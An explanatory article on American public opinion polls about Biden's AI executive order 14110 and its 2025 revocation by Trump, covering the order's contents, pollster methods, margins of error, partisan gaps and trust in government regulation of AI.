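# American public opinion polls on Biden's AI executive order and its repeal

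## What was the order, and what kinds of polls bear on it?

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main directive to federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. American pollsters have asked about regulating AI many times since 2023, but only a few asked about the order, and almost none asked about repealing it. Most claims about what the public thought of the repeal are therefore based on answers to other questions.

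### What the order did

The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), fills 36 pages. Most of it is instructions for agencies to write guidance, file reports or start programmes. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a summary from Congress's research service, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies.

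The order's firmest requirement for private companies concerned safety tests. Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to get information from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies had to report their training plans, their steps to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, or $10^{23}$ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Harris and Jaikaran cite an estimate that no model had yet crossed the higher threshold. The order did not require companies to get a licence or government approval before releasing a model.

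The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and red-team testing. It also required the Commerce Department to study watermarks and other labels for AI-made content, after which the White House budget office would tell agencies how to label what they publish. Private companies did not have to label anything. To address discrimination, the Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on bias in AI hiring systems, and the housing department had to issue guidance on AI in housing decisions.

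Agencies also had to hire and train AI staff, and the larger ones had to name a chief AI officer. The National Science Foundation had to open a pilot version of a shared pool of computing power and data for research, and add at least four AI institutes to the existing 25.

### How it ended

Trump promised to undo the order less than five weeks after Biden signed it. He told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids* (Barton, 2023) also covered the rally, which took place on Saturday 2 December.

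The Republican Party (2024) put the pledge in its platform the following July. It objected that the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The two-sentence passage does not mention the order's safety-test reports, the part closest to what pollsters usually ask about.

Trump kept the promise within hours of his inauguration, as Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) reported. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Executive Order 14110 as one of 78 Biden-era actions to be rescinded. In the preamble, Trump called the previous administration's practices "deeply unpopular", but his examples were diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and he gave no reason specific to AI.

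Trump gave his reasons three days later, on 23 January, in a replacement order published in the Federal Register (2025). He wrote that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he set a federal policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to have agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The revocation therefore did not end every measure at once, and poll respondents could reasonably have interpreted "repeal" in different ways.

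### Three kinds of poll

Some polls name the order or describe its provisions. The main one is the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*, a 2023 survey of 1,132 registered voters in which 69% supported the order. Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*, from November 2023, instead asked about the order's ideas one at a time.

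Polls on repeal are even rarer. The only clear case is from July 2024, six months before the revocation, when the AI Policy Institute surveyed nearly 1,000 people online about what a second Trump administration should do on AI. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024), published in a POLITICO newsletter, reports the results, including those for a question on repealing the order.

The remaining questions, by far the largest group, are about AI regulation in general. They cover testing models before release, export controls, deepfakes, state laws, and whether Congress should do more. For example, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports interviews with 1,228 people between 19 and 21 January 2025, the days around the revocation. None of the poll's twelve questions concerned the order or its repeal.

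Writers have often used general polls to fill the gap. Before the order was repealed, TIME contrasted the pledge to repeal it with the public's broad support for a measured approach to AI. NYU Stern's *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024) cited a poll in which 80% of voters preferred mandatory safety measures and government oversight of new models. Such findings make it unlikely that most Americans wanted no rules at all. They are weaker evidence on whether Americans wanted to keep this order, because the questions were often about policies that were not in it.

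The January 2025 survey, for example, offered respondents "safety mandates" under which a company could release an advanced model only after a government oversight board had certified it. Biden's order did not require certification. People who chose the mandates might have found the order too weak, while some who rejected them might have been content with a duty to report test results. Questions about extreme risks also don't cover the order's guidance on housing and hiring, which is closer to what Republicans meant when they complained of left-wing ideas.

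Polls conducted before Biden signed the order cannot measure reactions to it. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* found that 66% favoured a federal ban on false or misleading AI images in political ads. The poll dates from the same month as the order, but its interviews ended on 23 October 2023, a week before the signing.

When a question attaches a policy to a president, people may answer partly about the president. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 84% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans had a favourable view of Biden in June 2026. General questions mostly leave out his name. It is hard to say how much including it would have changed answers about the order, since nobody seems to have run the same question with and without it.

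### Who the pollsters are

Both the best-known poll on the order and the one on its repeal came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023. In its launch release, AIPI said that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It also spoke of using public feeling to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

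None of this makes the numbers false. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) publishes toplines (the exact questions with overall results) and crosstabs (the same results by party and other groups), so anyone can check the wording. Many of its questions give arguments on both sides, but others do not. In June 2026, AIPI asked people whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, and 84% agreed. In the same survey, 59% supported government safety testing after reading a case for it and a case against. The two questions cover different things, but a one-sided statement is easier to agree with, so the 84% figure calls for more caution than the 59%.

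For its first survey, in July 2023, AIPI hired YouGov, a commercial firm with a large opt-in panel (people who signed up to take online surveys). YouGov often works for sponsors with a stake in the subject. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell, 2026), for example, reports a poll about vetting AI models that YouGov ran for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life. For the 2023 poll on the order, AIPI bought its own sample through Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents. University researchers use similar suppliers. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, drew 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels, including Cint, Dynata and Prodege.

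In a probability-based panel, the pollster picks the people instead. AP-NORC (2023), a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, describes how NORC recruits its panel, AmeriSpeak. NORC draws households at random from a national list that covers about 97% of American households, so that each household on the list has a known chance of selection. It then contacts the selected households by mail, email, telephone and home visits. Pew Research Center and Gallup, the two best-known non-commissioned pollsters on American public issues, also recruit their panels by random sampling.

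Ipsos runs probability-based surveys through its KnowledgePanel, but much of its quicker work uses opt-in samples. Its release on Biden's order omits the panel, sample size and field dates, so it is safest to give the poll no more weight than an opt-in poll.

### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters attach a margin of error to their results to allow for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, where a share $p$ gives a certain answer, the usual formula is

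$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In 95 of 100 random samples, the result will fall within the margin of error of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters normally quote it for $p = 0.5$. For a sample of 1,000 people, it is about 3.1 points either way. Party subgroups have wider margins because they are smaller, with about 5.4 points for 330 Republicans.

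The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of 3.8 points for its 1,132 voters, where the formula gives 2.9. Weighting is the usual reason for such a gap. A sample never matches the population exactly, so the pollster counts people from under-represented groups more heavily and others less. The results then depend more on fewer people, which increases the margin of error. If half of a sample of 1,000 counts twice as much as the other half, the sample is only as precise as a simple random sample of 900. If weighting explains the whole gap here, the 1,132 voters provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 670.

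The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reports margins of error that vary a good deal between surveys. Its January 2024 *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI* gives a margin of 5.1 points for a sample of ordinary size. The last column of the table below shows the same calculation for each poll.

| Poll | People | Simple formula | Reported margin | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
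| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 880 |
| AI Policy Institute, on the order, 2023 | 1,132 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 670 |
| AP-NORC, October 2023 | 1,017 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 570 |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2024 | 1,021 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 370 |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 780 |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 1,202 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1,070 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 540 |

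Only the AP-NORC poll used a probability-based panel, and its margin of error is wider than most of the other polls', so a wide margin does not mean that a panel is poor.

Comparisons between parties have a larger margin of error than the headline figure. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans for the June 2026 poll. The simple formula gives a margin of a little over 5 points for each group, or about 7 if weighting widens their margins as much as it widened the overall one. The estimates for the two groups can be off in opposite directions, so the margin on the difference between them is about 10 points. A party gap of six or seven points in one such survey may be due to chance, but the same gap across repeated surveys would be evidence of a real difference.

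For opt-in panels, even these figures are approximate. The formula assumes that the pollster knows each person's chance of selection, which nobody knows for volunteers. People who answer online surveys for small rewards may be more comfortable with technology than the general public, or more worried about it. Weighting corrects such a skew only to the extent that it follows the traits the pollster weights by. In June 2026 AIPI weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, none of which directly measures attitudes to technology. The margin for an opt-in poll therefore shows how much results would vary if the weighted panel behaved like a random sample. If the panel leans one way on AI, a larger sample from it will reduce the reported margin without correcting the lean.

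Probability-based panels can also be skewed, since many of the people invited never join or never answer, but they have the advantage of starting from a random draw. Question wording and order can also affect the results from any type of panel, as Fox News acknowledges in a method note. In a January 2025 AI Policy Institute poll, 56% favoured giving a permanent legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body set up under Biden to test AI models and write voluntary standards. The next question described a bill that would do this and also fund prizes, test facilities and shared datasets, and 47% of the same respondents supported it.

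## Did Americans support the order, and did they want it repealed?

Most voters supported the order when the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about it just after Biden signed it. In the only known poll question on repeal, from July 2024, 43% of Republicans and about 23% of Democrats were in favour. No pollster appears to have published results from the first months of 2025 on whether Trump was right to revoke the order.

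### Support for the order and its provisions

The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports that 69% of 1,132 registered voters supported the order and 15% opposed it, which leaves about 16% with no view. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents. The release gives no figure for Democrats, but if the three groups were about the same size, Democratic support would have been about 78%, or 14 points higher than Republican support. The news site Quartz put overall support at 68%.

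Quartz reported AIPI's poll result before Vice President Kamala Harris attended the British AI summit, which took place the same week Biden signed the order. Few respondents can have read much about the 36-page order by then, so most were probably reacting to AIPI's description of it. AIPI's release does not include that description, but it lists the most popular provisions, including ones that "prevent companies from training powerful AI models without Americans' knowledge". Biden's rule was weaker, because companies had to inform the Commerce Department but not the public. If the questionnaire used a similar phrase, some respondents were supporting a stricter rule than the real one.

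In the same poll, 75% of these voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI, 18% thought it had done enough, and 6% thought it had done too much. Biden's order made federal research funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders for dangerous sequences. AIPI also asked about extending this requirement to companies without federal money, and 61% supported the extension while 12% opposed it.

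The 6% figure partly reflects the answers respondents could choose from. In January 2024, the AI Policy Institute gave 1,021 voters only two choices, and its *New Poll* reports 77% for doing more and 23% for doing less. The share who wanted more regulation had hardly changed since the autumn, and the 23% is close to the combined 24% who had answered "enough" or "too much" then. People who were content with the existing rules apparently picked "less" when it was the option closest to their view.

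Ipsos asked about the order's ideas separately in November 2023. More than 70% of Democrats and more than 70% of Republicans supported each of four:

- standards for testing that AI systems are safe
- best practices for detecting AI-made content
- guidance to prevent AI discrimination in housing and other federal programmes
- cooperation with other countries on responsible AI

The result on discrimination is the most surprising, given Republican politicians' complaints about the order. But Ipsos described the guidance by its purpose, which was to keep software from discriminating, and few people will say they oppose that. More federal money for AI research had less support, from 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans.

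In early 2024, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, told 1,231 likely voters that the Biden administration had recently "taken new actions" on AI and asked whether they supported each of three follow-up measures. *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a slide deck from the communications firm Seven Letter, gives the wording. Risk assessments of AI in critical government sectors had 73% support and 15% opposition. A national research database of AI data, software and models had 68% support and 16% opposition. Hiring more AI specialists across the federal government had the least support, with 57% in favor and 28% opposed.

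In both surveys, checking AI for danger was more popular than spending money or hiring staff. Hiring and research were a substantial part of the order, so the 69% figure probably overstates support for some of its provisions.

### The question on repeal

In the July 2024 AIPI poll that Robertson reported for POLITICO, Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to want the order repealed, but "only 43 percent" of Republicans did. Robertson presented this as a warning to Republicans who were ready to support Trump's promise to repeal it.

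The warning may be too strong. Robertson does not give the share of Republicans who opposed repeal, the share who were unsure, or any figure for voters as a whole. On other questions in the poll, about three in ten people chose "not sure", including 29% of all respondents on how strict Trump's AI policy should be and 30% of Trump voters on whether to ease rules on power generation. If 30% of each party were also unsure about repeal, Republicans supported it by 43% to 27% and Democrats opposed it by 47% to 23%. Republicans may therefore have leaned towards repeal, although 43% support rules out overwhelming demand for it.

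The result for Republicans is also imprecise because the sample included few of them. Robertson does not report how many, but in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, which was about the same size, the margin of error for Republicans was about 7 points after allowing for weighting. Ipsos (2024) reported a margin of 6.1 points for the 273 Republicans in a poll from the same month as the repeal question. Republican support for repeal could therefore have been from about 36% to 50%. The 20-point gap between the parties is more certain, because it is about twice the margin of error for such a difference.

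Wanting the order repealed was not the same as wanting no regulation. AIPI offered three paths for a second Trump term:

| Path for AI policy | All | Trump voters | Biden voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strict as possible | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| Remove barriers, but add rules to make AI safe | 38% | 44% | 35% |
| Remove all regulations | 4% | 3% | 5% |

Only 3% of Trump voters chose to remove all regulations, so most Republicans who favoured repeal cannot have wanted to end all AI rules. Many may have wanted to replace Biden's rules with others, which is roughly the middle option.

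### The weeks around the revocation

AIPI's survey of 19 to 21 January 2025 did not ask about the order, but some of its questions were closely related. Transformer, the AI newsletter that commissioned the survey, published the main findings in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Asked to choose between safety mandates and no regulation, 73% of respondents chose the mandates and 7% chose no regulation. Support for the mandates was 74% among both Democrats and Republicans. Respondents also preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful systems to no regulation, by 48% to 18%.

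None of these choices matches Trump's revocation of the order that week. The mandates, which included a government certification board, went further than Biden's order. Under "no regulation", only people who used AI illegally would face any rules, whereas the revocation left existing federal and state laws in place. Someone could therefore reject "no regulation" and still support repealing the order.

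The question on the US AI Safety Institute was the closest to a question about the repeal. The AI Policy Institute explained that a law would keep this Biden-era body as "a stable institution regardless of administration". Overall, 56% were in favour, 12% opposed and 32% unsure. Democrats supported it by 63% to 11% and Republicans by 48% to 14%. But 38% of Republicans were unsure, and the question described the institute's mission in flattering terms without mentioning Biden.

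Pollsters asked about many of Trump's first actions that month. YouGov's *Donald Trump's presidency* (2025) lists 16 that the firm asked 1,168 adult citizens about between 22 and 24 January, including the removal of the White House's Spanish-language website and a rule on the architecture of federal buildings. The only one about AI was a plan to build AI infrastructure, which 35% supported and 38% opposed. The document omits 82 of the survey's questions, so YouGov could have asked about the revocation, but no such question has been found.

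Other early surveys have the same gap. *After Week 1, Voters Have a Slightly Favorable View of Trump*, by Todaro and Blank for Data for Progress, discusses ten of his actions, none of them on AI. The results reported in Ipsos' *Support for some Trump executive orders is mixed* (2025) don't include AI either. *Do Americans support Trump's Day 1 executive orders*, by Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2025) for the Associated Press, reviews earlier polling on immigration, pardons, energy and several other subjects, but not AI.

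Even sponsors with a direct interest in AI policy did not ask about the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, hired the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 2,076 registered voters in mid-February. The only question about Biden's record in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) was whether he had done enough about China's theft of and access to American technology. Nearly half thought he had done too little and 30% thought he had done enough, but the order barely touched this issue.

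The best substitute for a poll on the revocation is one that Ipsos (2025) ran for Reuters from 31 January to 2 February, with a probability-based sample of 1,032 adults. It found that 30% supported "placing fewer restrictions around how AI systems are developed and used", while 65% were opposed. According to Ipsos' *Support remains mixed for executive orders and actions* (2025), the questions covered orders and proposals from Trump's second week in office. Of the ten policies in the survey, the AI policy had the least support, overall and among Republicans.

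Republicans opposed fewer restrictions by 53% to 43%, and Democrats by 74% to 25%. The poll had 321 Republicans, giving a margin of error of almost 7 points after weighting, so it is not certain that most Republicans were opposed. Only 5% of respondents skipped the question, but Ipsos offered no "not sure" option, which some of the 34% who were "somewhat" opposed might have chosen. Still, strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 31% to 7%. Survey respondents also have some tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, which here would have increased support for deregulation.

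The Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025), a survey of 1,170 likely voters conducted between 6 and 10 February, also found support for regulation. In the poll, 57% wanted more regulation of AI, 7% wanted less, 15% wanted no change and 21% had no opinion. Among Republicans, 51% wanted more and 9% wanted less. The institute is a free-market think tank, so these results are hard to attribute to a sponsor's preference for regulation.

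Together, the Ipsos and Cicero polls make it likely that more Americans would have opposed the revocation than supported it if asked directly. The polls don't show whether the same was true of Republicans, because neither mentioned an order signed by Biden.

### Did the wording produce the support?

One objection to the polls on the order is that they described it by its aims. Polls on another Biden order, which Trump had just cancelled, show the problem. Morning Consult's *Trump's Drug Pricing Executive Order Is as Unpopular as His Jan. 6* (2025) reports that more than half of voters, and 27% of Republicans, disapproved when Trump ended an order designed to lower the cost of prescription drugs. That week, YouGov asked about revoking "a law that lowers the cost of prescription drugs", and 17% were in favour. Most people like cheaper medicine, whatever they know about the measure. Similarly,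 a question about standards to make AI safe mentions the order's benefit but not the work it created for companies and agencies.

Results from two pollsters give some evidence of how much wording can change answers about AI. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. YouGov had recently found support of 58% to 61%, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had called for a pause and that others disagreed, whereas one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000 leaders in favour. The two organisations used different panels, so wording may not explain the whole difference. A drop of that size would take support for Biden's order from 69% to about 60%, which is still a large majority.

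Biden's name could also have swayed answers in either direction. YouGov tries to avoid this in its tracking of Trump's policies by leaving out politicians' names and arguments for and against. Neither Biden nor Trump had much of an advantage on AI in January 2024, when AIPI asked voters whom they trusted more on the subject. 32% chose Biden, 29% chose Trump and 36% were unsure.

The July 2024 poll gives the clearest sign that politicians' names affected people's answers. Trump and Biden voters were one point apart on making AI policy as strict as possible, but Republicans and Democrats were 20 points apart on repealing Biden's order. Disagreement about the order's contents might explain some of that gap, but the parties had been close together when Ipsos asked about most of its provisions. If Biden's name put Republicans off, the 64% of them who supported the order in 2023 would understate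 how many liked its contents. Support for federal checks has also outlasted Biden's presidency. In May 2026, with Trump in office, Mitchell reported that 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet AI models.

### People with no prior opinion

A harder objection to answer is that many respondents had never thought about the order before being asked about it. Rethink Priorities warned that AI policy was "likely novel to most respondents" and that polls might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. In its own survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. Even in February 2025, only 49% of the voters in ARI's poll were familiar with ChatGPT or its Chinese rival DeepSeek. The executive order was surely less well known, though AIPI and Ipsos do not report how many respondents had heard of it.

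Some of the 69% who supported Biden's order had probably just heard a description they liked. Only 16% of respondents had no view on the order, even though it was days old. Three months before the signing, The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 30% of voters had no view on whether a federal agency should regulate AI, and about the same share were unsure about the AI Safety Institute in 2025. Respondents are unlikely to have known more about the order than about the general idea of an agency.

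People can also support a measure without caring much about it. When ARI asked voters to choose any number of AI issues for the Trump administration to address, 63% picked national security and 30% picked discrimination. Yet more than 60% had supported the order's guidance on discrimination when Ipsos asked about it directly.

Support mostly held when AIPI stated the opposing argument, which is the best reply to both objections. In its 2023 poll, voters could say that tests and monitoring of large training runs were important and should be stronger, or that they put undue restrictions on companies. 71% chose the first view and 10% the second. In January 2025, AIPI asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards without giving an argument against them, and 68% were in favour and 9% opposed. It then asked the same people again, adding the argument that such rules are burdensome, deter innovation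 and make AI harder for everyone to access. Support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%. Among Republicans, support fell from 66% to 64%.

The comparison would be stronger if AIPI had put the two versions to separate groups, because people who have just supported a policy may not want to reverse their answer one question later. AIPI also wrote both arguments, and it tested them on particular rules instead of the order as a whole. University of Maryland researchers got a similar result when they presented arguments before asking for a decision. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five of the domestic proposals.

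## How far apart are Republicans and Democrats on regulating AI?

The parties usually differ by about 10 points on whether AI needs more regulation, and majorities of both usually say it does. They differ more on whether the government can be trusted to regulate it, and they swapped places on this after Trump returned to office. The two questions are separate because someone can want stricter rules and still doubt that the government will write good ones.

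### Do people want more regulation?

In August 2024, five months before the repeal, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about it not going far enough. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.) Overall, 58% chose "not far enough" and 21% chose "too far". RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* gives these totals but wrongly treats them as opinions of what the government had already done. Pew asked about the future, so someone who liked Biden's order could still have feared that later rules would be too weak.

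Gallup found the same gap at a higher level of support. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. The word "maintain" implies that suitable rules already existed, but Gallup did not ask which rules people meant. The survey came out in 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, so a Republican who liked the remaining rules and a Democrat who wanted Biden's back could have given the same answer.

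Support is lower when the question mentions strict rules. In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues overstate the agreement when they conclude, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, that the parties are "of one mind". They base this partly on finding that party had no significant effect once they controlled for traits such as age, income and ideology. Ideology and party overlap heavily, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans, whose actual answers still differ by 12 points.

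YouGov's own questions give similar results. In January 2023, 77% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans supported making companies audit their algorithms for bias, according to Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI*. Republicans were therefore backing an idea close to what Biden's order later said about discrimination, before his name was attached to it. In September 2024, YouGov found that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, notes in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that this was the industry Americans most wanted to regulate. One likely reason is distrust of AI. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April, 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions.

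The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, found a much wider gap between the parties. In February and March 2026, it asked a probability-based panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% said too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. When Annenberg repeated the question in June and July, the figures were 68% overall, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done about the right amount fell from 38% to 31%.

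The increase could be due to chance. The 95% range for the overall change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also ran a more sensitive test using only the 1,241 people who answered both times, and that range still just includes zero. The range for the roughly 500 Republicans in each survey would be wider. The results for independents are even less certain. Annenberg first announced that 72% of them had said "too little" in the spring, but its August document gives 61% for the same survey.

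Annenberg's was the only question that had people judge the government's record, which in 2026 largely meant Trump's. Some Republicans who want strict rules may be reluctant to say Trump has done too little, while Democrats have no such difficulty. A Vanderbilt University poll from the same period supports this explanation. When Vanderbilt's pollsters asked whether people favoured regulating AI, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats did, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The 5-point difference may be chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with Republicans being 24 points less likely to want regulation.

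The table shows these results alongside those of an April 2023 Fox News poll of registered voters on how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI.

| Pollster and date | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April 2023 | Federal regulation is very or somewhat important | 82% | 71% |
| Pew, August 2024 | Worry more that regulation won't go far enough | 64% | 55% |
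| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Maintain safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Vanderbilt, March 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are about half the size of the 20-point gap on repealing Biden's order. The main exceptions are questions about a president's record and questions about expanding the government. In a Monmouth University poll, 70% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans favoured creating a federal agency to regulate AI. Republicans seem to object more to new federal bodies than to rules for AI companies.

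### Do they trust the government to do it?

Gallup's respondents were also divided on whether the government should be in charge. Almost all (97%) agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% thought the government should write them. Nearly as many (53%) wanted companies to agree on a shared set, and respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. More people wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release (72%) than wanted the government to run them (48%).

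Pew has asked directly about confidence in the government, and the results by party reversed between 2024 and 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares the August 2024 survey with one of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The table also includes a related March 2025 question about whether people trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively.

| Little or no confidence or trust in | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
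|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | August 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| The US to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 38% | 56% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | February 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | August 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | February 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Both government surveys had more than 5,000 respondents, so chance cannot explain changes of 9 points among Republicans and 20 among Democrats.

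The simplest explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party holds the White House. Fox News polls, which sample from voter files, fit this closely. In April 2023, under Biden, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had at least some confidence that the government could properly regulate AI. In June 2025, under Trump, 30% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely changed, from 39% to 38%.

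The timing also fits. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI in Pew's March 2025 survey. The interviews began nine weeks after Trump took office and months before his administration published its AI Action Plan. The wording differs from Pew's other two surveys, so the percentages are not comparable, but Republicans already trusted the US to regulate AI more than Democrats did. Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, but probably few people had followed AI policy closely.

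In a January 2026 Fox News poll, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%) were among the few groups in which most people trusted the government to properly regulate AI. Conservatives are usually wary of federal regulation, so their answers probably reflect confidence in Trump. Some may also have taken "properly regulate" to mean regulating lightly.

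Some of Pew's other results are harder to explain by the president's party alone. Democrats lost more than twice as much confidence as Republicans gained, whereas a simple swap between the parties would have produced roughly equal changes. Views of AI companies also split along party lines, even though elections don't decide who runs them. Feelings about AI itself changed too. Between 2023 and June 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life fell by 9 points among Republicans, to 50%, and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats. Trump's promotion of AI may have made some Republicans more favorable toward it and some Democrats less so.

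Democrats may also have been reacting to Trump's policies. In March 2025, 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI, well above the share who trusted the United States to do so. This may reflect a preference for strict rules, since the EU has a detailed AI law, or Democrats may just like the EU more than Republicans do.

The president's party is probably the main cause of the partisan reversal, because views changed so quickly and so few people knew much about AI policy. Polls cannot cleanly separate this effect from a reaction to policy, since Trump revoked the order on the day he took office. Democrats' views changed more than Republicans', and a reaction to policy could explain part of that change.

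Even with a Republican president in office, 61% of Republicans still had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in February 2026. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes Republicans as generally divided on whether federal policy would ensure appropriate use, while most Democrats and independents thought it would not.

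Low confidence in the government to regulate AI is a poor guide to what people think of regulation. In Pew's 2024 survey, 55% of Republicans worried more that regulation would not go far enough, and 70% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate effectively. These shares add up to 125%, so at least 25% of Republicans must have held both views. By the same calculation, at least 18% of Democrats held both.

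### What do people think after hearing both sides?

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested whether people who distrust the government oppose giving it new powers over AI, using a survey that gives respondents more information than a normal poll. Respondents read a short briefing on an issue and a proposal for dealing with it, rate how convincing they find arguments for and against the proposal, and then make a recommendation. Experts from each side of the debate review the material for accuracy and balance.

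The researchers surveyed registered voters in March 2024, when Biden's order was in force, and 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, after its repeal. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the first survey, reports very large majorities in both parties for seven proposals then before Congress or federal agencies. CISSM gives the 2025 results by party, along with the earlier totals:

| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
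|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before a decision-making AI program goes into use | 81% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| Government audits of programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 72% | 74% | 77% | 76% |
| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 84% | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 75% | 77% |

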